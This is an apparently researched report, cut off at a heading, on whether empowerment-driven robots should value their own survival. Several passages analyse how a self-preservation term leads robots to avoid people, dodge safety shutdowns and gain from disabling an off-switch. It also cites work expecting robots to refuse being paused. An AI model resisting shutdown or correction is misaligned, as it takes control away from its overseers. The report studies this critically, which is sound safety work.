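# Robot self-maintenance derived from human empowerment, without a goal of self-preservation

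## Human empowerment as a robot's objective

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's possible actions can change what the agent later perceives. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a person or a robot. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for artificial creatures. Later work applied it to helping people, by having a robot choose actions that keep a person's empowerment high. Such a robot clears obstacles and stays out of the way without being told what the person wants.

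Designers who make human empowerment a robot's objective can also reward the robot for preserving its own ability to act, or they can leave that reward out and see whether the robot maintains itself anyway, since a broken robot can't help anyone. The choice affects safety, because a robot that values its own survival has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Engineers usually steer adaptive machines with a utility function, a formula that scores situations, and they have to design a new one for each task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's original motive, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, was to find one that would work everywhere. A chimpanzee with high status and a person with money in the bank could each do many different things if they wanted to. The paper's rule of thumb is "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*,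 give the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

### From actions to bits

To turn this into a number, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated acting as sending a message. The agent sends a sequence of *n* actions into the world, and *n* steps later its own sensors receive whatever the actions led to. Information theory has a standard quantity for the most that such a channel can carry, the channel capacity, and empowerment is the capacity of this particular channel:

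$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

Here $A_t^n$ is the sequence of *n* actions starting at time *t*, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading afterwards, and $p(a_t^n)$ is a probability distribution over the action sequences. $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits the reading provides about the actions. It equals the uncertainty about the reading before the actions are known, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A high value therefore requires varied outcomes that depend reliably on the actions. The maximum is taken over all possible distributions $p(a_t^n)$, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

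If each action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, as Salge and colleagues show. Each doubling of the options therefore adds one bit. For example, a person who can reach 2 rooms at home alone and 8 with a robot's help has log2 2 = 1 bit of empowerment alone and log2 8 = 3 bits with the robot. The robot contributes the difference of 2 bits, which the person would lose if it stopped working.

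Actions add less to empowerment when their outcomes are unreliable. Suppose one button opens the left door and another opens the right. When the wiring works, the two buttons give 1 bit of empowerment. If a fault swaps the doors on one press in ten, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the swap happens at random on half of all presses, empowerment is zero, although a door still opens every time.

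Empowerment depends as much on what an agent can perceive as on what it can control. Klyubin and colleagues calculated it for an agent on an endless square grid that can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is about 5.93 bits. A box that the agent can push raises the value near the box, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also affect where the box ends up. If the agent cannot perceive the box, the extra bits disappear, even though the box still moves. For a robot that serves a person, this means that a change the person never notices adds nothing to that person's empowerment.

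A dead agent has zero empowerment, the lowest possible value, because all its actions have the same effect. The same is true of a robot that has broken down or is switched off.

### Having options without using them

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes how a robot can maximize empowerment. For each available action, the robot predicts the next state and computes that state's empowerment, averaging if the action could lead to several states. It then takes the action with the highest value. The distribution that achieves the maximum in the formula serves only to score states. The robot never acts it out, so it does not exercise every option it has secured.

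Empowerment measures the options available, whether or not they are used. In one example from the literature, an agent may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, because jumping is one more thing it could do. It will not jump, because at the bottom it would have fewer options and a hard climb back. If its footing is uncertain, it will also keep a short distance from the edge. Similarly, the robot in the house scores 3 bits for making eight rooms reachable, even if the person spends the whole day in the kitchen.

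The horizon, the number of steps *n*, is the main setting that the formula leaves to the designer, and it strongly affects the robot's behavior. With a short horizon, the robot might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit. But it would count an environmental law only as a loss of empowerment, since such a law restricts people today and benefits them years later. Salge and Polani accept that their short-horizon version is best suited to immediate obstruction and danger. The mathematics allows a longer horizon, but the computation required grows steeply with its length.

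### Three channels between a person and a robot

A person and a robot in a shared world each have a set of actions and a set of perceptions. Salge and Polani picked out three channels from actions to perceptions, with the robot maximizing the capacity of each. They proposed these capacities as replacements for the Three Laws of Robotics, one for each law, which the novelist Isaac Asimov set out in a 1942 story. Asimov wrote his laws in ordinary language, so a robot that follows them has to know what "harm" or an "order" is, whereas computing channel capacity requires only a model of which actions lead to which perceptions.

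| Quantity | From | To | Asimov's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | the person's actions | the person's perceptions | First: do not injure people or let them come to harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | the person's actions | the robot's perceptions | Second: obey people's orders |
| Robot empowerment | the robot's actions | the robot's perceptions | Third: protect yourself |

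Salge and Polani tested human empowerment in a simulation where a laser beam bars a person's way but does not harm the robot. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment moves into the beam to block it, but only when the person is near enough to walk through. Standing right beside the person lowers their empowerment because the robot is in the way. Both results come from the same calculation, without specific rules about lasers or crowding people.

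Transfer empowerment rewards the robot for staying where the person can affect it and for reacting reliably. In one simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, and transfer empowerment is high wherever there is a clear line of sight. People could learn such regularities and use their own movements as commands, though Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is far from obeying spoken orders. Transfer empowerment also overlaps with human empowerment, and the two would be identical if both the person and the robot could sense everything.

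Only robot empowerment concerns the robot's own fate. The Third Law holds that a robot "must protect its own existence" unless this conflicts with the other two. A broken-down robot has zero empowerment, so a robot that maximizes its own empowerment avoids breaking down without a separate penalty for being destroyed. It also keeps its freedom of movement. In a 2013 experiment that Salge and Polani describe, a physical robot had to follow a person through a room with obstacles. It kept clear of the walls and avoided a narrow passage, where it would have had fewer possible moves. Avoiding the passage could leave a person waiting on the far side, and such conflicts are among the reasons for leaving the robot's own empowerment out of the objective.

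To compute any quantity that involves the person, the robot has to recognise people and have some model of what they can do and perceive. Salge and Polani presented the scheme as a proof of principle in simple simulated scenes and did not claim that it is a full account of ethical behaviour.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Channel capacity does not depend on whether anyone would care about the outcomes. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give an example in which a robot that maximizes capacity prevents a person from reaching their goal. The person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can enable the actions that reach the goals, or it can block those actions and enable a board of seven on-off switches that have no bearing on any goal.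 With the goal actions enabled, the person can attain any of the four goals for certain, but only 13 histories are possible, or about 3.7 bits. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, so the robot enables the board.

They designed that example to make the measures disagree. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, they found that capacity and a score that rises with goal attainment ranked states in broadly similar ways, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. That figure overstates the agreement, since every outcome in those environments was a possible goal and there were no useless switches to provide.

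Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. A goal is a set of states of the world, for instance all the states in which the window is open. The robot does not try to find out which goal a person actually has. It works with a wide family of possible goals and a model of how the person would act in pursuit of each. For a person *h*, a goal *g* and a present state *s*, the capability $C_h^g(s)$ is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the average capability in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if the world has come to an end state without the goal. In effect $C_h^g(s)$ is the probability that the person would attain the goal, with a reduction for delay. One person's power is then

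$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

where the sum runs over all the possible goals, and $\zeta$ (zeta), a number above 1, sets how strongly the measure favours reliable attainment. (This $I_h$ has nothing to do with the mutual information above.) Someone who could attain any of *k* goals for certain has log2 *k* bits, the same as in the count of rooms. The two measures part company over chance. An earlier version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes give a sum of 2, hence 1 bit. The coin tosses put four outcomes within reach at a probability of one half each, and with $\zeta = 2$ the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, hence 0 bits.

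Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$, partly because it is symmetric. The person's empowerment is −log2 *k* bits when chance alone picks among *k* outcomes and +log2 *k* bits when the person has full control. With this setting, an unreliable robot lowers the person's empowerment in the house example. If the person can always reach 2 rooms alone, but can reach the other 6 with the robot's help only half the time, the sum is 2 + 6 × ¼ = 3.5, which gives about 1.8 bits instead of 3.

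If the model of the person includes mistakes, more options are not always better. Adding an option never lowers channel capacity, but on Heitzig and Potham's measure, a long menu makes each goal harder to reach. They derive the best menu length from how reliably the person chooses.

### Power over time

A robot usually serves several people, and its actions have effects for years. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine individual power twice more. Across people, present power is

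$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $\xi$ (xi), a positive number, sets how much weight goes to whoever has least power. With $\xi = 1$, taking one person's last bit cannot be made good by any gain, however large, to one other person who started with a single bit. To look further ahead, the robot takes each possible future and adds up a penalty for every step of it:

$$D = \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma_r^{j}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+j})}$$

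Long-term power, the quantity that guides the robot, comes from averaging over those futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right]$$

The current state is $s_t$, and $s_{t+j}$ is the state *j* steps later. The robot's discount factor $\gamma_r$, between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less. The positive number $\eta$ (eta) sets the aversion to variation in power over time, and $\rho$ (rho), also positive, sets the aversion to uncertainty. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over possible futures, given how the robot and the people behave.

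The penalty $2^{-\eta P}$ grows as people's power falls. With $\eta = 1$, it is 1/8 when they have 3 bits of power and 1/2 when they have 1 bit. The minus sign in front of the logarithm turns a small total *D* into a high score. For one person, with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all at 1 and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a very long run at 3 bits gives *L* of about −3.6, and the same run at 1 bit gives about −5.6. The scores differ by 2 bits, the same as the difference in power. It doesn't matter that both are negative, since the robot only compares scores. A permanent loss of power raises the penalty at every later step, rather than at just one step as a brief loss does.

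Heitzig and Potham have the robot choose its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more probable, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. They do this to hedge against errors in the robot's model and against aspects of power that the measure leaves out.

### Valued for its own sake, or as a means

None of these formulas contains a term for the robot's own power, so the robot matters only through its effect on people's prospects. Yet Heitzig and Potham expect, on theoretical grounds, that a robot with this objective will "protect its own existence and functionality". Salge and Polani had already conjectured, also from theory, that self-protection and responsiveness to people might both emerge from human empowerment alone, given a long enough horizon and a good enough model of the future.

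The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". The EA Forum's reference page *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* also calls this terminal value, and contrasts it with instrumental value, which a thing has through its effects on other things. An agent can value self-preservation in either way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) expect self-preservation to arise in AI agents mainly as an instrumental goal, because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. They add that people might also build it in on purpose, some only because they want a more human-like companion.

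Whether an empowerment-driven robot values its own ability to act as an end in itself or only as a means depends on its objective. Salge and Polani considered a weighted sum of their quantities, which, leaving out transfer empowerment, is human empowerment plus *w* times robot empowerment. If *w* is above zero, the robot's ability to act is a terminal value, and the robot will give up some of people's options to keep it. If *w* is zero, the robot has only instrumental reasons to charge its battery or avoid a fall, and those reasons last only as long as people's options depend on its working.

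## The case for and against a term for the robot's own empowerment

A self-term is any part of a robot's objective that rewards the robot's own empowerment or survival as an end in itself. In the weighted sum that Salge and Polani considered, *w* multiplies this term. Researchers have given self-terms to a wheeled robot, a simulated robot and a character in a video game. In each case the term steers the machine away from breakdown but also gives it reasons to keep its distance from people.

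### A follower robot and a safety shutdown

In CORBYS, a European research project on machines that work alongside people, Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) programmed a wheeled robot to follow a co-worker around a room. They added the robot's own empowerment as "an incentive to not get stuck". A stereo camera located the person and a laser scanner found the obstacles. A statistical model, trained on 950 recorded data points, predicted where a given pair of wheel speeds would take the robot. The team used this model to calculate the robot's empowerment at regularly spaced points across the room, and stored the values as a map. Open floor scored higher than corners, because walls block some of the robot's possible movements there.

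While the robot was running, the program scaled the map so that points closer to the person scored higher, and the robot moved along high-scoring points. In one run, it curved around the obstacles instead of staying straight behind the person, and ended up at the same distance but in a place from which it could continue in more directions. The same preference kept it out of the narrow passage described earlier, even though the person was on the other side. The map combined only the robot's empowerment and its distance from the person, so the scores could not change if the person needed help beyond the passage.

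Leu and colleagues relied on two safeguards other than empowerment to stop the robot from running into people. They set the score to zero by hand everywhere within one metre of the person, and a separate circuit cut power to the wheels whenever an obstacle came too close.

Salge and Polani simulated a simplified version of this set-up in which the low scores near the person result from the calculation itself. A safety shutdown turns the simulated robot off whenever the person is within a fixed distance, so the robot's empowerment is zero inside that distance. Its empowerment is also reduced just outside, because the person might step forward during the three steps that the robot looks ahead. The program accounted for this by sampling 2,000 random paths that the person might take.

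They then gave the robot a more accurate model, in which the person was walking towards the upper left of the scene. The low-scoring area moved the same way and its boundary became sharper. Salge and Polani infer that a robot could keep its empowerment high while quite close to a predictable person, as long as it stayed behind them. Better prediction therefore lets the robot come nearer to people, and also helps it avoid its own safety shutdown.

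Human-to-robot transfer empowerment rises slightly in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because there the person can stop the robot by stepping forwards or release it by stepping back. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared quantity, here the robot's position, is limited, so if one party has full control, the other has none. A term for the robot's own empowerment therefore makes the robot compete with the person for control over the robot.

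### A game companion that weighs its own survival

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, put the helper's empowerment and the person's into one objective. The helper is a companion, a computer-controlled character that supports the player of a simple dungeon game. Player, companion and enemies take turns. On each turn a character can move one step, shoot in the direction it faces, or wait, and it dies when it runs out of health points. For each action open to it, the companion predicts the moves that would follow and computes the expected value of

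$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{companion}} + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{transfer}}$$

It then takes the action with the highest total. Transfer empowerment here measures how much the companion's actions can influence the player's perceptions, and it keeps the companion close enough to help. All the quantities are calculated over the next two turns. Leaving transfer aside, the companion will give up as much as 0.4 bits of the player's empowerment to keep one bit of its own, because its own empowerment has a weight of 0.2 and the player's has a weight of 0.5.

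Guckelsberger and colleagues included the self-term because they wanted the companion to secure its existence and its ability to act "in order to support the player long term". But the formula adds 0.2 for every bit of the companion's empowerment, whether or not the player benefits.

In a corridor the companion can't move sideways, so its own empowerment is low. If only the self-term guided it, it would stay in the middle of the room while the player went on, much as the wheeled robot avoided the passage. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, which is the default, the pull towards the player was strong enough that the companion followed.

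The player could also shoot the companion. At first the companion's model of the player treated every possible move as equally likely, so it assigned some probability to a shot whenever the companion stood in the player's line of fire, and the companion tended to keep out of the way. Salge recalled in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* that the companion "was also very afraid of you", because the model in effect treated the player as "kind of a psychopath".

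Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this with a "trust" function, which removes from the companion's predictions any player action whose probability of reducing the companion's empowerment to zero exceeds a set threshold. The predictions still include enemy shots. Without the player's fatal shots, positions near the player scored better, so the companion had less reason to flee.

The trust function changes what the companion expects the player to do, but not the companion's objective. That suits a game in which players seldom have a reason to shoot a helper. Salge and Polani suggest the same assumption for real robots, so that they deal with actual threats instead of guarding against malicious or careless people. But the owner of a real robot may have a good reason to switch it off. A trusting robot would stay within reach only because it wrongly expected the owner never to do so. With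 a more accurate model of the owner and the same term for its own empowerment, it would keep away again.

The last test forced a trade-off between the companion's survival and the player's health. One enemy threatened the companion and another threatened the player, who had health to spare. The companion escaped first and let the player take a hit. It then killed the player's attacker before the player could die, and dealt with its own pursuer. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

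A rough calculation shows how the same weights can lead the companion either to escape or to sacrifice itself. Suppose that the companion and the player have 4 bits of empowerment each, that a hit takes 1 bit from the player, and that the weights are 0.5 on the player's empowerment and 0.2 on the companion's own, ignoring transfer. If the companion escapes, the total falls by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it saves the player from the hit and dies, the total falls by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so it escapes. If the hit would kill the player, escaping would lower the total by 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the companion sacrifices itself. With a weight of 0.1 on its own empowerment, its death would lower the total by only 0.4, so it would sacrifice itself even to spare the player a 1-bit hit.

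Salge and Polani think that the companion escaping first may well be in the player's interest, since the player loses one life point and keeps a companion. This defence rests only on the player's future, so it suggests that the player's empowerment, counted over a long enough time, could justify the companion's caution without a term for the companion's own empowerment.

### Robot empowerment as a stand-in for human empowerment

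Salge and Polani develop this into a general argument. They argue that people build and program robots to increase their own empowerment, so a robot that preserves itself also preserves the options it gives people, and its survival has value for that reason. On this view, robot empowerment is a stand-in for the empowerment people will have later, which is harder to calculate. A robot that could calculate that directly would not need the stand-in.

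Suppose a robot is standing at the top of the stairs at night while the person it serves is asleep, and a fall would break it. If the robot looks only three steps ahead, the fall changes nothing the person could do within that time, so maximizing human empowerment gives the robot no reason to step back. If it looks ahead to the next morning, stepping back scores higher, because after a fall the person could no longer enter the rooms they can reach only with the robot's help. Adding a term for the robot's own empowerment would make the short-sighted robot protect itself too, but its caution would not depend on whether anyone will need it in the morning, as the far-sighted robot's does.

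This is the reasoning behind Salge and Polani's conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would look after itself without a self-term. They did not run a simulation to check it. If they are right, designers may also not have to decide how much weight the robot's survival deserves, because that would follow from how much people stand to lose.

Guckelsberger and colleagues similarly claimed that in their game the companion's integrity, meaning its continued existence and ability to act, "emerges from general player support". They suggested replacing the weighted sum with a strict order, in which the companion first maximizes the player's empowerment, then transfer empowerment, and its own empowerment last. Salge and Polani point out that nearly every action makes some small difference to human empowerment, so under any such order the top criterion almost always decides and the others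 rarely affect the choice. In practice, a strict order is therefore close to dropping the self-term.

One result from the game supports the reasoning about horizons, although it concerns the player's health rather than the companion's survival. With a lookahead of two turns, the companion protected the player only when the player was close to death. A character in the game keeps all its abilities until it loses its last health point, so a hit at full health made no difference within two turns. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion would even shoot the player now and then, because it made no difference to the score.

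Guckelsberger and colleagues solved the problem by making each lost health point lower empowerment immediately. The companion predicts that a character with half its health points left will succeed in only half its actions, and that the rest will have the same effect as waiting. Salge said that a much longer lookahead would also have worked, because the companion would have seen what the health points were for. The conjecture is that robot empowerment is likewise an artificial signal for something that a robot with a longer lookahead could work out.

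### Reasons to leave the term out

If a robot's survival matters because of what the robot does for people, long-run human empowerment already includes its full value, and a term for the robot's own empowerment counts that value twice. Take the person who can reach 2 rooms alone and 8 with the robot, and suppose the robot could give up its motors and battery to make a stair lift that let the person reach all 8 rooms without it. The person has 3 bits of empowerment either way, and would have more in the long run with the lift if it broke down less often than the robot. But a robot with 5 bits of its own and the companion's exchange rate of 0.4 adds 2 bits to the score for staying intact. It would refuse to make the lift even if the lift nearly quadrupled the number of places the person could reach.

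A tiny weight would make the double counting harmless, but the term would then have almost no effect. Salge and Polani ask whether any trade-off between the quantities can avoid being arbitrary. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights for their game by experiment and warn that the same values might not work in another game. They propose letting an automatic player try many settings and keep the best.

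Part of the difficulty is that a robot's empowerment depends on its hardware. Suppose an engineer replaces a robot's position sensor with one that is twice as fine in both directions, and the wheels are precise enough to make use of it. The robot can now distinguish four times as many final positions, which adds 2 bits to its empowerment. If each of those bits counts as much as 0.4 bits of the person's empowerment, the robot's survival is now worth another 0.8 bits of the person's empowerment, although the robot is no more useful than before. Salge and Polani note that the choice of sensors determines which differences in the world count. Designers can use that choice to focus a robot on the abilities they want it to keep, but if the robot also values its own empowerment, the choice changes how much of the person's freedom it will give up for itself.

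A self-term also rewards the robot when no person benefits. If the person moves out for good, the human term no longer distinguishes between a working robot and a broken one, while the self-term continues to reward open space, a full battery and distance from anyone who might come to collect the machine. Salge and Polani observe that a robot driven only by its own empowerment has no built-in reason to deal with people, and is likely to move away from them unless they do something useful for it, such as repairs. People are also hard to predict, which lowers the robot's empowerment. Salge and Polani expect that a robot still learning how the world works may avoid other agents at first, because its untrained model treats their behaviour as noise.

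The same arithmetic applies to shutdown. Suppose that a robot with 5 bits comes within reach of a person who presses its off-switch on one visit in ten. Its expected empowerment falls from 5 bits to 4.5. At the companion's exchange rate, that loss counts as 0.2 bits, so the robot will come only if the visit gives the person more than 0.2 bits. Disabling the switch would remove the loss, so the self-term rewards that too. A term for human-to-robot transfer empowerment has the opposite effect, but which term is stronger again depends on the weights.

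A robot without a self-term can still have a reason to avoid shutdown. Heitzig and Potham's objective has no self-term, yet they list "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused" among its possible effects. The robot would refuse because of what people would lose, so it would have no such reason if nobody depended on it. A self-term would give it a reason even then.

### Short horizons and faulty models

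The conjecture requires a horizon that may be too long for present robots to compute. Salge told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that the companion was tested in a game and not on a real robot mainly because channel capacity is difficult to compute far ahead in a rich environment. A robot that can look only a few steps ahead might serve people better with a term for its own empowerment than without one.

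Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied whether a designer should give an agent the designer's own goal. Their test agent was a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Reaching the next worm could require planning up to 8 steps ahead. If the bird planned too few steps, none of its plans reached a worm, so every move looked equally good and it wandered at random.

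Sorg and colleagues added an internal reward for doing things the bird had not done recently, which made it search systematically. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they looked for the mixture of the two rewards that led to the most worms. The added reward helped a lot at intermediate depths, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird did not plan, or at depth 8 and above, where the bird could always plan its way to the worm.

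For a robot, a self-term could play the same part as the bird's reward for novelty. The robot at the top of the stairs has a horizon long enough to include its own fall but too short to include the morning, when the person will need it. A reward for staying in working order can make up for that short horizon. The experiment suggests that this reward becomes less useful as the horizon grows, as the Salge-Polani conjecture would predict. It also suggests that a designer can choose the weight by trying many and keeping the one that leaves people with the most empowerment, though Sorg and colleagues had to repeat the search for every planning depth, even in a world of nine cells. The result also depends on how realistic the simulation is. If nobody in it ever needs to switch the robot off, the search would not reveal the harm a large self-term can do.

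A self-term computed over only a few steps can respond too late to a draining battery. If the battery will last another 50 steps, the robot's empowerment over the next three steps is as high as ever, and the term doesn't drop until the battery is almost empty. By then the charger may be out of reach. The term would drop earlier only if a falling charge gradually weakened the robot, as lost health points do in the corrected dungeon game.

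The term is also worth keeping because the robot's model of the person may be faulty. A robot can calculate its own empowerment without a model of the person, as long as it knows how its actions affect its sensors. Human empowerment gives it no guidance if it fails to detect the person. In Salge and Polani's laser simulation, human empowerment was the same at every position where the robot was too far away to affect the person. A robot that plans only a few steps ahead and is guided only by human empowerment would have no reason to look after itself in an empty house.

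An agent with the right goal can do very badly if its model is wrong. In another of the bird experiments, Sorg and colleagues let the bird plan without limit but hid the worm until the bird was in the same cell. The bird's model could not represent where the worm might be. Rewarded only for eating, the bird obtained fewer than 0.00001 worms per step, while a bird that moved at random obtained 0.006. With the reward for novelty, it obtained 0.0745, about two thirds of the 0.1153 that a bird with a full model could reach. The novelty reward helped because it did not depend on the part of the model that was wrong.

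A robot can estimate its own empowerment without predicting people when the hazards are stairs, walls and batteries. Wherever people can affect the robot, it must predict them to know its own future. The game companion fled from the player because its model of the player was wrong, and this error did harm only because the companion had a term for its own empowerment. For the hazards where such a term is dependable, a designer could also write a plain rule, such as returning to the charger when the battery falls below a set level. That rule would give the robot no reason to avoid people.

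### Self-maintenance as a basis for care

Some researchers want robots to value their own survival for reasons beyond convenience. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They argue that in an unpredictable world an intelligent agent "should hold its own meta-goal of self-preservation". They propose soft-bodied machines with a process similar to homeostasis, by which living things keep their temperature, energy and other bodily states within the range that life requires. They suggest that such machines might come to care about what they do.

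In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including Polani and Damasio, extend the argument from caring about oneself to caring about others. A physical agent can suffer irreversible damage, so it has to work to avoid states it can't recover from. The best general strategy is to keep its empowerment high over a long time. Other agents can increase or reduce its future options, which makes it useful to protect those it depends on. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that an agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and the rest of the world. It may come to treat partners that reliably coordinate with it as part of itself, and look after them.

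Here the objective makes the robot care for itself, and care for people is supposed to follow from that. This reverses the Salge-Polani conjecture, which derives the robot's care for itself from an objective that makes it care for people.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether it does. In their simplest environment, one agent has access to food and a partner has none. On each step the agent can eat or pass food to the partner. Both have an energy level that drops from high to low with a probability of 0.1 per step and recovers only with food. The run ends if either stays low for ten steps in a row. Each agent's drive is a number that grows as its energy moves away from the desired level, and the agent learns to reduce it. Yoshida and Man trained the agent under four conditions.

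| Condition | Agent can observe the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the agent's own | Agent learned to keep both fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no | no |
| Affective empathy | no | yes, at half weight | yes |
| Full empathy | yes | yes, at half weight | yes |

An agent that regulated only its own energy almost never passed food, even when it could see that its partner was hungry. Its own energy might fall during each step it spent passing food. Once half of the partner's drive counted as its own, the agent passed food often. When it could also see the partner's hunger, it passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

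The pattern held when the agent had to carry food across a small grid and infer the partner's energy from outward signs. Agents that could only read the signs kept the pair going for about 350 steps. An unfed partner that started at the ideal energy level would last about 333, so these agents contributed almost nothing. Agents with coupling lasted about 2,150 steps on average, and those that could also read the signs lasted 2,600 to 2,800.

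Yoshida and Man also tried an environment in which both agents could move, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. This is the kind of mutual dependence from which Christov-Moore and colleagues expect care to arise, but agents without coupling still did not learn to help.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the food-sharing work as support and read the coupling as an extension of the agent's self. The coupling is also a term for the partner's welfare, which the designers added to the objective with a weight they set at 0.5. It does for the partner what a human-empowerment term does for a person. All four conditions kept the agent's own drive, so the experiment shows that this drive was not enough to make the agent care for others, but can't show whether it is necessary.

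Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite simulations in which an agent maximizes the variety of its future actions and states. When the agent's representation included a pet's states, the agent gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move about more, without any explicit goal of helping. But the pet's movements added to the variety that the agent was maximizing, so the agent's objective indirectly rewarded the pet's freedom.

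They also expect vulnerability to make an agent more cautious. An agent that has learned that some losses are permanent should avoid gambles it can't reverse, even when the promised reward is high. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to avoid irreversible changes in the environment even without a self-term, because such changes can permanently close off people's goals.

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent with a drive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share people's priorities. This reply assumes that self-maintenance leads to shared priorities, but in Yoshida and Man's experiments, agents helped their partners only after the designers had put the partner's needs into the agent's drive.

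## How charging and repair follow from people's options

A robot whose objective has no term for itself can still have a reason to charge its battery or stop for repairs, because people have fewer options once it breaks down. Salge and Polani conjectured this without calculating a case, but a small example can make it precise. The robot's world model must include that it can break down and that this would lower people's empowerment. For each plan, the robot adds up people's expected empowerment at every step of its planning horizon. It chooses upkeep if that preserves more of people's options later than it takes away now.

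A person's empowerment is *y* while the robot works and *x* once it has stopped. The difference *d* = *y* − *x* is the robot's contribution. In the house with eight rooms, *y* is 3 bits, *x* is 1 bit and *d* is 2 bits.

A broken robot may also leave people worse off than if they had never had one, for example by blocking a doorway, and *x* has to include that harm. Designers can raise *x* by making a robot fail harmlessly. *RaccoonBot* (Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt, 2025) describes a forest-monitoring robot that travels along a wire and locks itself in place if its power fails.

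### A worn robot and a one-step repair

The following example is original to this report. At each step, a worn robot has a 5% chance of breaking down permanently, and if it does, it gives no help from that step on. A repair takes one step, during which the robot helps nobody, and then prevents all further failures. The robot adds *d* bits to the person's empowerment at every step in which it works.

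Without the repair, the robot is still working at step *k* with probability 0.95^*k*. The expected number of working steps over a horizon of *H* steps is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} 0.95^{k} = 19\,(1 - 0.95^{H})$$

With the repair, it is *H* − 1.

| Horizon (steps) | Working steps without repair | Working steps with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.30 | 4 |
| 6 | 5.03 | 5 |
| 7 | 5.73 | 6 |
| 20 | 12.19 | 19 |
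| 100 | 18.89 | 99 |

Repair first becomes the better choice at a horizon of 7 steps. At 6 steps, the robot does very slightly better by carrying on and risking a breakdown.

The robot should repair itself immediately or not at all, because it gains nothing by waiting. If it works for one step and then stops for repair, it still gets 19 working steps out of 20, but only if it survives the first step. That risk lowers the expected number of working steps to 0.95 × 19 = 18.05.

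Over 20 steps, repair gives people 19*d* bits and neglect gives them 12.2*d*, so repair is better whether the robot contributes a tenth of a bit or ten bits. A barely useful robot therefore maintains itself as carefully as a very useful one, as long as upkeep takes only the robot's own time.

### Repairs that people pay for

If a repair uses people's money, parts or labour, it lowers their empowerment for a while. Let *c* be that loss in bits, added up over all the steps for which it lasts. Repair then pays only if

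$$d \times \left[(H-1) - 19\,(1-0.95^{H})\right] > c$$

The bracket is the number of working steps the repair saves, which is 6.8 over 20 steps. Suppose paying for a new part leaves the person with one bit less for 10 steps, so *c* is 10. If the robot contributes 2 bits per working step, the repair saves 13.6 bits and is worth buying, but at 1 bit per step it saves only 6.8 bits and the robot should carry on unrepaired. The repair breaks even at a contribution of about 1.5 bits per step.

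The robot also has to count the work that neglecting its upkeep would leave to people. If it runs out of power in the hall and someone can carry it to the charger, the breakdown isn't permanent, so the robot loses less by ignoring its battery. But carrying it takes the person time and effort, and if the robot's model leaves these out, the robot will rely on people to do its upkeep.

### Horizons that are too short

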